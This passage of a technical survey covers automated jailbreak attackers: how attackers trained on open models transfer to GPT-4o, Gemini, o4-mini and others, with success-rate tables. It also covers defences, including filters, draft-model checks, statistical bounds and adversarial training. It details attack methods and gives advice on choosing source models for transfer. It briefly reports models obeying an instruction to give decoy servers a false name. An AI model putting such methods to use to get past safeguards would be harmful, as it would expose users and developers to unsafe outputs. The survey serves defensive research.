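- **Attacker reuse:** an attacker model trained against one target writes new prompts for another, with its weights frozen.
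- **Continued training:** an attacker model starts from what it learned on one target and keeps training on the new target's answers.

AmpleGCG writes its suffixes without seeing any of the new target's answers, while some other attackers read each answer before writing the next message. An attacker that reads answers can adapt to a new target even when the attacker's own weights are frozen, so its success is weaker evidence that the new target shares the weaknesses of the model it was trained against.

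When an attacker trained against one model continues training on a new target, its results reflect what it learned from both. Comparing it with an attacker trained from scratch on the new target shows how much the earlier training helped. AdvPrompter's warm start did well in this comparison, but starting on a Llama model did not help RL-Hammer's attacker when its training continued on GPT-4o.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

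To attack closed models, Liao and Sun trained a version of AmpleGCG on suffixes that GCG had optimized against four open models at once, two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. They tested it on 50 AdvBench requests. To reduce false positives, they added the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 as judges and checked the flagged answers by hand.

| Method | Suffixes per request | GPT-3.5-0613 | GPT-3.5-0125 | GPT-4-0613 |
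|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, universal suffix | 1 | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| GCG, universal suffixes from every round | 140 | 28% | 56% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 74% | 92% | 6% |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 80% | 98% | 12% |

Adding a fixed phrase to each of the 400 suffixes raised the GPT-3.5 figures to 90% and 99% but lowered the GPT-4 figure to 8%. Scores on 50 requests can only be multiples of 2%, so the 99% must be rounded or come from a different number of requests. Paulus and colleagues likewise found that AdvPrompter's suffixes transferred better than universal suffixes.

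AmpleGCG scored 12% on GPT-4 by breaking six of 50 requests, with 400 attempts at each. Six successes in 20,000 attempts would be enough for that score, so the success rate per attempt could have been as low as 0.03%.

The high scores on GPT-3.5 are probably due largely to how easy it is to break. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that replaces a few tokens in a request with suggestions from BERT, trying one replacement after another. Before any attack training, it drew unsafe answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo on 84.5% of requests according to Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier, and 38.5% according to OpenAI's moderation service. If an untrained attacker can succeed this often, a trained attacker's success on the same target is weak evidence that anything specific it learned has transferred.

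### Telling transfer from an easy target

The same problem affects comparisons between open models. In *TrailBlazer*, Yoon, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that chooses among five edits to a jailbreak template. It is much like the agent of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, but it has a record of its last few attempts. Yoon and Qian's team compared it with RLbreaker, an older agent without one. They trained both agents on each of three open models and then ran them unchanged on the other two, with up to 50 queries per request. GPT-4o scored the answers, and only those with the highest possible score counted.

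| Trained on | Llama 3.2 11B, TrailBlazer / RLbreaker | Qwen3 14B, TrailBlazer / RLbreaker | gpt-oss-20b, TrailBlazer / RLbreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 96% / 37% | 95% / 89% | 1% / 1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56% / 53% | 97% / 90% | 5% / 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% / 41% | 95% / 94% | 85% / 4% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that TrailBlazer generalizes strongly across models in most cases. But success on Qwen3 is weak evidence of transfer, because every agent jailbroke it on at least 89% of requests, even the RLbreaker agent trained on gpt-oss-20b, which had learned almost nothing useful against that model. Agents trained on other models almost never succeeded on gpt-oss-20b.

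TrailBlazer scored 94% on Llama after training on gpt-oss-20b, far above any RLbreaker agent, which is a clear case of transfer. After training on Qwen3, it scored 56%, about the same as RLbreaker. RLbreaker did better on Llama after training on Qwen3 than after training on Llama, so chance differences between training runs may be large.

An untrained attacker is a better baseline, and *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Its method, TRACE, trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to hold conversations of up to five messages. Ordinary GRPO gives every message the same advantage, whereas TRACE gives more credit to earlier messages whose removal makes the target's answer less harmful. To measure this, it deletes one earlier exchange at a time from a successful conversation and has the target answer the final message again. By this test, 47% of the earlier messages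 were necessary.

In failed conversations, TRACE assigns more of the blame to messages that stray from the subject, or that are unusually blunt or mild compared with messages at the same stage of successful conversations with the same target.

The attackers trained on AdvBench, and the researchers tested them on 414 requests from three other benchmarks. The table averages the results across those three benchmarks, with one conversation per request. The HarmBench classifier judged the conversations and also supplied the training reward.

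| Trained on | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 43% | 21% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 43% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87% | 80% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 84% | 87% |

He and colleagues report that the attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42% on the targets it had not trained on, while the one trained on gpt-oss-20b averaged 72%. These averages exaggerate the difference because they cover different targets, and the 72% includes Qwen2.5-7B, the easiest of the three targets. On Llama, which was new to both attackers, the figures were 41% and 57%, a difference of 16 points instead of 30.

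Attack training carried over only partly to new targets. Training against Qwen2.5-7B raised the success rate by 48 points on that model and by 18 to 22 points on the other two. Training against gpt-oss-20b raised it by 59 points on that model and by 34 points on Llama.

### Results on newer closed models

TRACE attackers also worked well on closed models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, with one conversation per request and the HarmBench classifier again as the judge.

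| Trained on | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 71% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | 69% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 75% | 80% | 78% |

These are high rates for a single attempt by a small model, though each attempt can include five messages and the attacker receives every answer. The judge probably inflates them somewhat. When He and colleagues rescored the open-model results with GPT-4o as the judge, the average for the attacker trained on two models fell from 87% to 78%, and its score on Llama fell from 87% to 69%. With Llama Guard 4 as the judge and five attempts per request, the same attacker still scored 97% on GPT-4o and 93% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

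Reused prompts can also work on closed reasoning models. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a small agent called AGR learns to choose among 17 ways of revising a prompt, and GPT-4 carries out each revision, up to five per prompt. The researchers ran AGR against the open model Qwen3-8B, then tried the successful prompts on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with the majority of three human labellers 96 times.

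The table compares AGR with three other methods, including AutoRAN, an earlier attack designed for reasoning models.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 21% | 2% | 3% |
| PAIR | 32% | 19% | 27% |
| AutoRAN | 90% | 50% | 52% |
| AGR | 96% | 64% | 71% |

The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 150 requests. If every column counts the same requests, about 67% of AGR's successes on Qwen3-8B carried over to o4-mini and 74% to Gemini. For PAIR, 58% carried over to o4-mini and 85% to Gemini. AGR therefore leads PAIR on the closed models mainly because it succeeded on three times as many requests on Qwen3-8B. Only about a tenth of the successes from GCG's gibberish carried over.

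The newest closed target in this group of studies, GPT-5.4-mini, was much harder to jailbreak. Chen and colleagues trained their token-replacing attacker against a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, rather than a chat model. The attacker changed tokens in about 16,800 prompts from a public jailbreak collection and earned a reward when the classifier became less confident in the correct label. They hoped that changes that mislead a safety classifier would also get past a chat model's safety training. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that drew an unsafe answer from GPT-5.4-mini.

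| Judge | Trained attacker | Untrained attacker | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.4% | 2.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 16.0% | 15.6% | 3.0% |

Training added 5 points under one judge and 0.4 under the other, and the trained attacker's scores have standard errors of 2.6 and 3.7 points, so there is little evidence that skill learned on the classifier transferred to this model. The comparison with PAIR also depends on the judge. PAIR scored three times as high as the trained attacker under Llama Guard but about a fifth as high under the moderation service. Training may have helped more on GPT-3.5-Turbo, where it raised the success rate from 38.5% to 58% under the moderation service but by only 4 points under Llama Guard.

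### Shared data and similar processing

Attacks may transfer because language models learn from much of the same text, which is the idea behind the theory of Inpainting. A narrower version of this explanation is that some models share fine-tuning data. Vicuna learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT, so attacks developed on Vicuna might work especially well on GPT-3.5. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) tests this with RAILS, a per-prompt search that swaps tokens at random and keeps the best result, using only output probabilities. RAILS trains no attacker, but running the same search on several source models shows how transfer depends on the source.

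For each request, they kept up to 20 prompts that had worked on the source model and tried them on the closed models, with a harmfulness classifier as the judge. The second column of the table gives the average number of search rounds before the first success on the source model, a rough measure of how well that model resists.

| Source | Rounds to first success | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
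|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12 | 51% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen-7B | 22 | 71% | 10% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61 | 51% | 15% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 173 | 68% | 15% | 32% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | – | 83% | 12% | 51% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | – | 61% | 22% | 41% |

Training on ChatGPT conversations does not seem to have helped Vicuna as a source for attacks on GPT-3.5, since it tied for last place among the single sources. The test is small, as the percentages imply only 41 requests, but Qwen led by 20 points, whereas Vicuna would be expected to lead if that training helped.

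Another possibility is that different models process harmful requests in similar ways internally. AGR's reward relies on such a pattern. As a language model writes each word, it gives different weights, called attention, to the earlier words. In 100 attacks on Qwen3-8B, Lin and colleagues found that successful prompts drew less attention to harmful words in the prompt and more to harmful words in the model's reasoning. They fitted a straight line that separated successes from failures on these two measures, and rewarded the agent for moving prompts further onto the successful side.

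The resulting prompts worked on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is consistent with those models sharing the pattern, but outsiders cannot measure attention inside a closed model. Replacing the attention reward with GPT-4's harm score lowered success on Qwen3-8B from 96% to 88%. That experiment did not measure transfer, so the prompts might have transferred just as well without the attention reward.

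The effects of similar processing and shared data are also hard to separate, because models that learn from similar text may come to process it similarly. None of these experiments changes one while holding the other fixed.

### Choosing the source model

The evidence is clearer that attacks transfer better from source models with stronger safety training. In the RAILS results, models that took longer to break were better sources for attacks on Gemini. They were also slightly better sources for attacks on GPT-4, but by only two requests, and the pattern did not hold for GPT-3.5. The TRACE and TrailBlazer results also favour resistant sources, since attackers trained on gpt-oss-20b did better on Llama than those trained on a Qwen model.

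The TRACE conversations suggest that an attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B can learn to make openly harmful requests early, which fails against stricter models. Among successful attacks on Qwen, 34% contained such a request in the second message, compared with 7% for gpt-oss-20b. Attacks often recovered from an early refusal on Qwen but rarely did on gpt-oss-20b.

Strictness cannot be the whole explanation, though. If models differed only in strictness, an attack that worked on the stricter of two models would also work on the other. But the attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b scored 57% on Llama, compared with 78% for the attacker trained on Llama itself. The attacker trained on Llama scored 51% on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 80% for the one trained on gpt-oss-20b. This suggests that the two models resist attacks in different ways.

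This is an argument for training on several models, but the evidence is mixed. The attacker trained on two models scored 90% on Qwen2.5-7B, the only open target in the TRACE table that it had not trained on, while the attackers trained on either model alone scored 87%. The evidence from Gemini is stronger. The two-model attacker had not trained on any Google model, yet it beat the attacker trained on Gemma, Google's open model, by 8 to 11 points. He and colleagues did not train an attacker on several weak models, so this advantage could come from either the variety of its source models or their strength.

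Nurlanov and colleagues say that the key driver of transfer is optimizing across models with different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and that more varied sources consistently help, but their own results are less consistent. Combining Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen gave the best results on GPT-3.5 and Gemini, but did slightly worse on GPT-4 than Llama 2 alone. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 then raised success on GPT-4 from 12% to 22% and lowered it on GPT-3.5 from 83% to 61%. Tokenizers cannot explain these opposite changes, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same one.

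### Specializing in one target

An attacker can also transfer poorly because it has overfit to its training target. He et al. tested this by changing the reward while keeping the source model the same. One version of TRACE adds a penalty for messages that draw a refusal.

| Trained on → tested on | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 84% |
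| Qwen2.5-7B → gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 31% |

The penalty made the attackers better on their own targets and much worse on others. This is the cleanest of these experiments because, in each comparison, the attackers with and without the penalty trained on the same model. Differences in the models' training data, internal processing or safety training therefore can't explain the result.

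It also weakens the argument that attackers trained against models with weak safety training transfer poorly. The Qwen-trained attacker in the earlier TRACE table appears to have been trained with the penalty, since its scores on its own target exactly match that version's. Without the penalty, an attacker trained on Qwen did better on gpt-oss-20b than the Llama-trained attacker in that table. Some of the poor transfer that He and colleagues attribute to Qwen's weaker safety training may therefore come from the penalty.

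Other methods show the same trade-off between success on the original target and transfer to other models. In the RAILS experiments, suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model used in the search, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. RL-Hammer's attacker had early success against a robust model but lost it as it specialized in attacking an easy one. An attacker who plans to switch targets may therefore do better to stop training early, or to choose a version by testing on a model not used in training.

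### What the closed-model results leave out

Researchers cannot freely choose which closed models to test. Chen and colleagues did not test stronger models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro because even a handful of harmful prompts could get their account banned. Published results may therefore overrepresent older models and providers that tolerate testing. Success on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 is weak evidence that an attack will work on the models that have since replaced them.

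A company's product may also have defences that the bare model lacks. Nurlanov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test input or output filters. On open models, simple defences made a large difference in some cases. Llama Guard 3 reduced AGR's success on Qwen3-8B from 96% to 72%. A standard reminder to behave responsibly cut TrailBlazer's success on Qwen3 14B from 97% to 28%, but on Llama 3.2 11B only from 96% to 84%.

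The choice of requests matters most on resistant targets. TrailBlazer trained its attacker on AdvBench. Against Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the attacker did almost as well or slightly better on HarmBench, but against gpt-oss-20b its success rate fell from 85% on AdvBench to 54% on HarmBench. Transfer tests that reuse AdvBench, such as AGR's main closed-model test, change the target but not the kind of request, and a real attacker may need to change both.

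Success rates are hard to compare directly across these studies because each allows a different number of attempts, from one conversation for TRACE to 20 prompts for RAILS and 400 suffixes for AmpleGCG. With two more attempts, the success rate of the TRACE attacker trained on two models rose from 75% to 89% on GPT-4o.

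## What defenders can infer from an attacker's outputs

The developer of a closed model can collect attacks from its users' messages or run a trained attacker against the model before release. Either way, it has adversarial prompts, a record of which worked and, unlike most attackers, the model's weights. The conclusions it can draw depend heavily on which attacker wrote the prompts.

### Recognizing an attack

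A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. It easily catches GCG's gibberish, but Paulus and colleagues measured an average perplexity of at most 159 for AdvPrompter's suffixes. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter with a threshold of 175.6, taken from earlier work. The two papers may have measured perplexity differently, but a filter with that threshold would probably let most of AdvPrompter's attacks through.

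A perplexity filter doesn't stop every generator of gibberish. Liao and Sun reported that AmpleGCG still succeeded on about 80% of requests against one. High perplexity is therefore a side effect of how GCG searches, and an attack can work without it.

Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also block more ordinary users. Even at 175.6, the filter accepted only 88% of harmless prompts about writing, reasoning and general knowledge, compared with 98% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. At these rates, if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the filter would block about 120 harmless prompts for every attack it could catch, and Llama Guard 2 would block about 20. However, Llama Guard 2 recognized only 71.6% of the readable prompts that an AutoDAN search produced against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

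A developer can also look for attacks in the target's internal activity. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the target's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The probes were over 80% accurate at predicting whether a jailbreak would succeed, compared with 50% for guessing, but they did not generalize to attack methods absent from their training data. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and harmless prompts become separable in a model's early layers. But its training and test jailbreaks trace back to one public collection, and it did not test GCG or PAIR. Neither study shows that a probe would recognize the output of a new attacker.

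### Training a filter on a few examples

Developers can try to stretch a few known attacks into a broader defence. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, did this in three steps:

1. **Observe.** Collect between one and a few successful jailbreaks for each of six strategies, such as PAIR, requests written in a cipher, and conversations that drift slowly toward a forbidden subject.
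2. **Multiply.** Have a language model summarize the strategy behind each example and then write a similar attack for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. **Train.** Fine-tune Llama Guard 2 on the examples, the new variants and ordinary user prompts, then set its threshold so that it refuses about as often as before.

The filter was tested on new attacks that used the same strategies and on attacks that used altered versions of them. For example, the filter was trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code and then tested on requests in Morse code. With one observed example of each strategy, the average attack success rate across three target models fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the altered ones.

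Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers trained the filter only on the observed examples, repeated to fill the training set, the average attack success rate over both tests was 12%. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per strategy, it was 1.3%. The ability of the model that wrote the variants mattered less: switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, and some stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

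A simpler defence used text patterns that a language model wrote to match the known attacks. It also cut the ASR more than fifteenfold on the same strategies, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions than the fine-tuned filter did, probably because it matched the attacks' wording.

Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks themselves, and no attacker trained against the finished filter. The researchers acknowledge that people who know how a developer responds may find attacks that exploit the response. The method also assumes that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, and that the first few successes do limited damage. The researchers consider the method inadequate by itself where a single answer could cause serious harm.

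A trained attacker could supply the initial examples, but one that has collapsed to a single trick would supply that trick many times. Multiplying those examples would give the filter a large training set that covered only one kind of attack.

### When no attack succeeds

One successful jailbreak proves that the target has a flaw, no matter how the attacker found it, but someone has to check that the judge classified it correctly.

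A run with no successes proves less. The largest per-sample success chance α that would still produce N failures in a row at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − α)^N = 0.05

For large N, the solution is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that α is below 0.1%. An attacker with a success rate of 0.1% would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next 3,000 attempts, so the result is only modestly reassuring if attackers can keep trying. A limit of one in a million would require about three million failures.

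The limit applies to the average over the requests in the test. If the 3,000 attempts were 30 attempts at each of 100 requests, the limit for any single request is 9.5%, because it rests on only 30 attempts. One request could have an α of 9.5% and the other 99 an α of zero, and the average would still be below 0.1%.

Public sets of requests are also a poor guide to what users will ask. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates the risk of rare jailbreaks across many deployed copies of a model, expanded a small public set to about 2,000 requests by writing variants. These were still too few to represent real use, so the paper treats the share of hostile traffic as an adjustable number.

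A judge that misses successes also weakens the limit. If it detects only 26% of them, as the BERT-based judge described earlier does, the limit after 3,000 attempts rises from 0.1% to almost 0.4%.

A single refusal doesn't show that a prompt is safe, because a target model whose output is partly random may refuse it once and comply the next time. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that sampling several answers to each prompt revealed harmful ones that a single sample missed.

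The most serious restriction is that α describes only one attacker. Suppose a developer has blocked attack A, but attack B always works. An attacker that has collapsed onto A might write B once in 10,000 attempts. It would have a 74% chance of failing 3,000 times in a row, and the developer's upper limit of 0.1% on α would be correct. But an attacker retrained against the new defence could learn to write B every time, which would make its α 100%.

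### Forecasting failures from near misses

The 3/N limit counts all failed attacks equally, although some come much closer to working than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close each query came by computing the probability that the target would give a harmful answer, even if that probability was far too small to produce one in the test.

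They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. They found that its logarithm roughly follows a power law,

−log Q(n) ∝ n^(−c)

so every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log Q by the same factor. The method fits this curve to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extends it to larger numbers. In the example below, −log₁₀ Q falls from 8 to 6 between the two measured rows, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies that factor twice more.

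| Queries | Chance that the most dangerous query gets a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers, and would have no sign that the most dangerous query was becoming much more dangerous.

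In the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3,000-fold. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

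Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a program can compute it without generating any answers. A smaller test instead sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

They also used the forecasts to choose between two attack-writing models, a cheap one that could write many queries and a better one that could write fewer. Their choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the right choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time.

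Some rare failures are too unlikely even for this approach. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by splitting each rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. The method needs the model's weights, and the paper tests it only on transformers with one, two or four layers, where the rare event was the choice of a particular next token. It was usually more accurate than an older method that tends to overestimate the risk, but the older method scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily. A developer worried about catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

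All of these estimates assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues state that they do not cover attackers who adapt. Mode collapse makes the problem worse because the ten most dangerous prompts may be near copies of one another, in which case the curve through them describes variations on a single attack.

### Attack types nobody has seen

Developers also need to know how many kinds of attack their tests have missed. Good–Turing estimation gives an answer from the sample alone. If N successful attacks include f₁ types that appear exactly once, the chance that the next success will be of a new type is approximately

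f₁ / N

If a sample of 1,000 successful jailbreaks includes 20 tactics that appear only once each, about 2% of future successes should use a tactic that the sample doesn't contain. The more tactics that appear only once, the more tactics the sample has probably missed.

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The estimate is useful even before a tester finds any errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the first error would itself be a new type of behaviour, so the next input is no more likely to reveal an error than to reveal something new.

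The guarantees are loose, however. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the method to false statements by language models, bounds how far the unseen share can exceed its average. With 3,000 samples, the bound allows a 5% chance that the excess is more than 3.2 percentage points. That is over 30 times the 0.1% limit that 3,000 straight failures give.

Mode collapse can make the estimate misleading. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, the PPO attacker's 939 or so successes fell into only three groups. At most two of those groups could have had a single member, so the estimated chance of a new type was at most 0.2%. That was probably accurate for the PPO attacker, but defenders could have learned almost nothing from it about the target's other weaknesses. Stable-GFlowNet found many more of them.

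By contrast, nearly all of Jailbreak-R1's successes were distinct, so the estimated chance that its next success would be new was close to 100%. A developer looking for undiscovered flaws would learn more by continuing with Jailbreak-R1, despite its much lower success rate.

### How suffixes act inside the model

Attack outputs can also help explain why attacks work. A chatbot's software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced how GCG suffixes influence the model through these tokens. The researchers made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimized for one request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

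Information moves between tokens only through attention, so the researchers could block one path at a time. When they stopped the final fixed tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly every successful attack failed. Blocking the same path still defeated most attacks for most suffixes when they wrote an affirmative opening for the model, so the attacks were not failing just because the model no longer began by agreeing. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention results at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, which made the failed attack work in most cases.

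They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes. If Y is the total that attention adds to the last token before the answer, and Y_S is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

⟨Y_S, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

All token scores add up to 1, so a dominance of 0.8 means the suffix supplied 80% of the total. GCG's suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. The model seems to refuse less because it uses very little information about the request when it starts its answer.

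Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, so dominance explains only part of the difference between suffixes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that needs no training. For every prompt, it takes the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the final tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their strength.

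| Target | GCG success before | GCG success after | Change on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

The attacks in this test were older than the defence, so the results do not show what a search against the protected model would find. Readable attacks may not rely on the same mechanism, since even the hand-written jailbreaks had much lower dominance. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that GCG's suffixes could still strongly activate the target's internal refusal process, while PAIR's prompts often activated it only partly. A defence built on one attacker's mechanism may therefore do little against another's.

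Attacks published for this kind of research can also be used to train new attack models. Ben-Tov and colleagues released their suffixes with scores for how harmful the resulting answers were. Rajput and Subramanyam later trained SALSA on that collection, using the scores to select suffixes that had worked.

### Trying the prompt on a small model first

Because attacks often transfer between models, a defender can test a suspicious prompt on a small model before passing it to the target model. In the safeguard that Cai and colleagues propose, a draft model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 answers to each prompt. The safeguard blocks the prompt if Llama Guard 2 flags more than 15% of the answers (at least four) as unsafe. The answers can be poor because the user never sees them.

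The safeguard can block an attack even if the small model doesn't produce an unsafe draft every time. If each draft had an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, the safeguard would block the prompt 59% of the time. At 40%, it would block the prompt 98% of the time. The safeguard still accepted 98% of harmless prompts, because they almost never produced unsafe drafts.

The better of two draft models reduced missed attacks by an average of 57% for GCG but only 8% for AutoDAN, compared with using Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone. Checking a prompt took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Waiting for the large model's full answer and then checking it took up to 334 seconds on the slowest target.

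Cai and colleagues did not test any trained attackers. AdvPrompter writes readable text, as AutoDAN does, so the 8% is probably the better guide to how much the drafts would help against it. Cai and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to fool both the draft model and the target because the two split text into different tokens. That difference is weak protection against attackers trained on several models at once, which have often done well on models with different tokenizers.

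It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from transfer. One of the draft models, OPT-125M, had no safety training, so it has no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Its unsafe drafts may show only that the request is harmful, which would still be useful when the attack has hidden the harm from the classifier.

### Which generator wrote the attack

If a developer could tell which generator had produced an attack, it could get a copy of that generator, sample thousands more attacks and train a filter on them. No published study seems to have tested this on trained jailbreak writers, so the evidence comes from related problems.

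The closest older work is on attacks against text classifiers, such as changing a few letters so that an abusive comment passes as harmless. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) collected 1.5 million of these from 12 attack methods. Their system detected whether a text had been altered with 91.7% accuracy and identified the method with 66.7% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing. They expected this to be useful because many attackers use whatever public tool is most convenient.

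*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy servers designed to identify the language model behind a cyberattack. The servers required visiting agents to name their model and write short documents before they could obtain fake credentials. The system identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs, mostly because agents correctly stated which model they were. Writing style alone identified the model 36% to 54% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing.

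When Pasquini and colleagues told six of the models to give a false name, the models did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy in identifying the model from its stated name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. However, nobody had told the agents to disguise their writing.

A developer may only need to know that several attacks share an author. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions with different AI agents by the sequence of tools the agents used and the wording of the prompts. A pair of sessions from the same campaign scored higher than an unrelated pair 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. In real traffic, unrelated pairs would vastly outnumber related ones, so most high-scoring pairs could be false matches. Park and colleagues built the test data themselves and left out attackers who can see the detector's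 scores.

These results make it plausible that trained attackers leave recognizable traces, and an attacker that has collapsed into repeating itself should be the easiest to identify. Generators trained on similar data may be much harder to tell apart. For instance, AmpleGCG and SALSA both learned from GCG suffixes, so a classifier might detect GCG's style in both but fail to distinguish their suffixes. A classifier limited to a fixed list of generators would also misattribute a new generator's output to one on the list.

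## Training the target against the attacker

A developer with a trained attacker can use its prompts to teach the target to refuse. The attacker can then train again on the improved target, and the two can keep going. Let S(D, A) be the rate at which attacker A succeeds against target D, and let U(D) be the target's usefulness on harmless requests. The developer wants to find

min over D of max over A of S(D, A), subject to U(D) ≥ u

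where u is the lowest usefulness the developer will accept. This is a minimax problem. The inner maximum scores each target by the best attack that exists against it, and the outer minimum picks the target with the lowest such score. Without the condition on usefulness, the solution would be a target that refuses everything.

No program can search every possible attacker, so researchers train an attacker along with the target, updating the two models in turn or together. Suppose there are only two attacks, A and B, and learning to refuse one makes the target forget the other. The attacker uses A until the target learns to refuse it, then switches to B. The target learns to refuse B and forgets A, so the attacker goes back to A. A target that refused each attack half the time would limit the attacker to a 50% success rate, but these updates never settle there. One remedy is to keep training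 on old attacks, as *Active Attacks* does.

Training can also drive a target toward refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports an example from latent adversarial training on Llama 3.1 8B. XSTest includes 250 harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The model answered 92.4% of them before the training and 0.4% after it.

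In the example with two attacks, measured success is 0% whenever the target has just trained and 100% whenever the attacker has. More generally, for any attacker A₀ and any sufficiently useful target D₀,

min over D of S(D, A₀) ≤ min over D of max over A of S(D, A) ≤ max over A of S(D₀, A)

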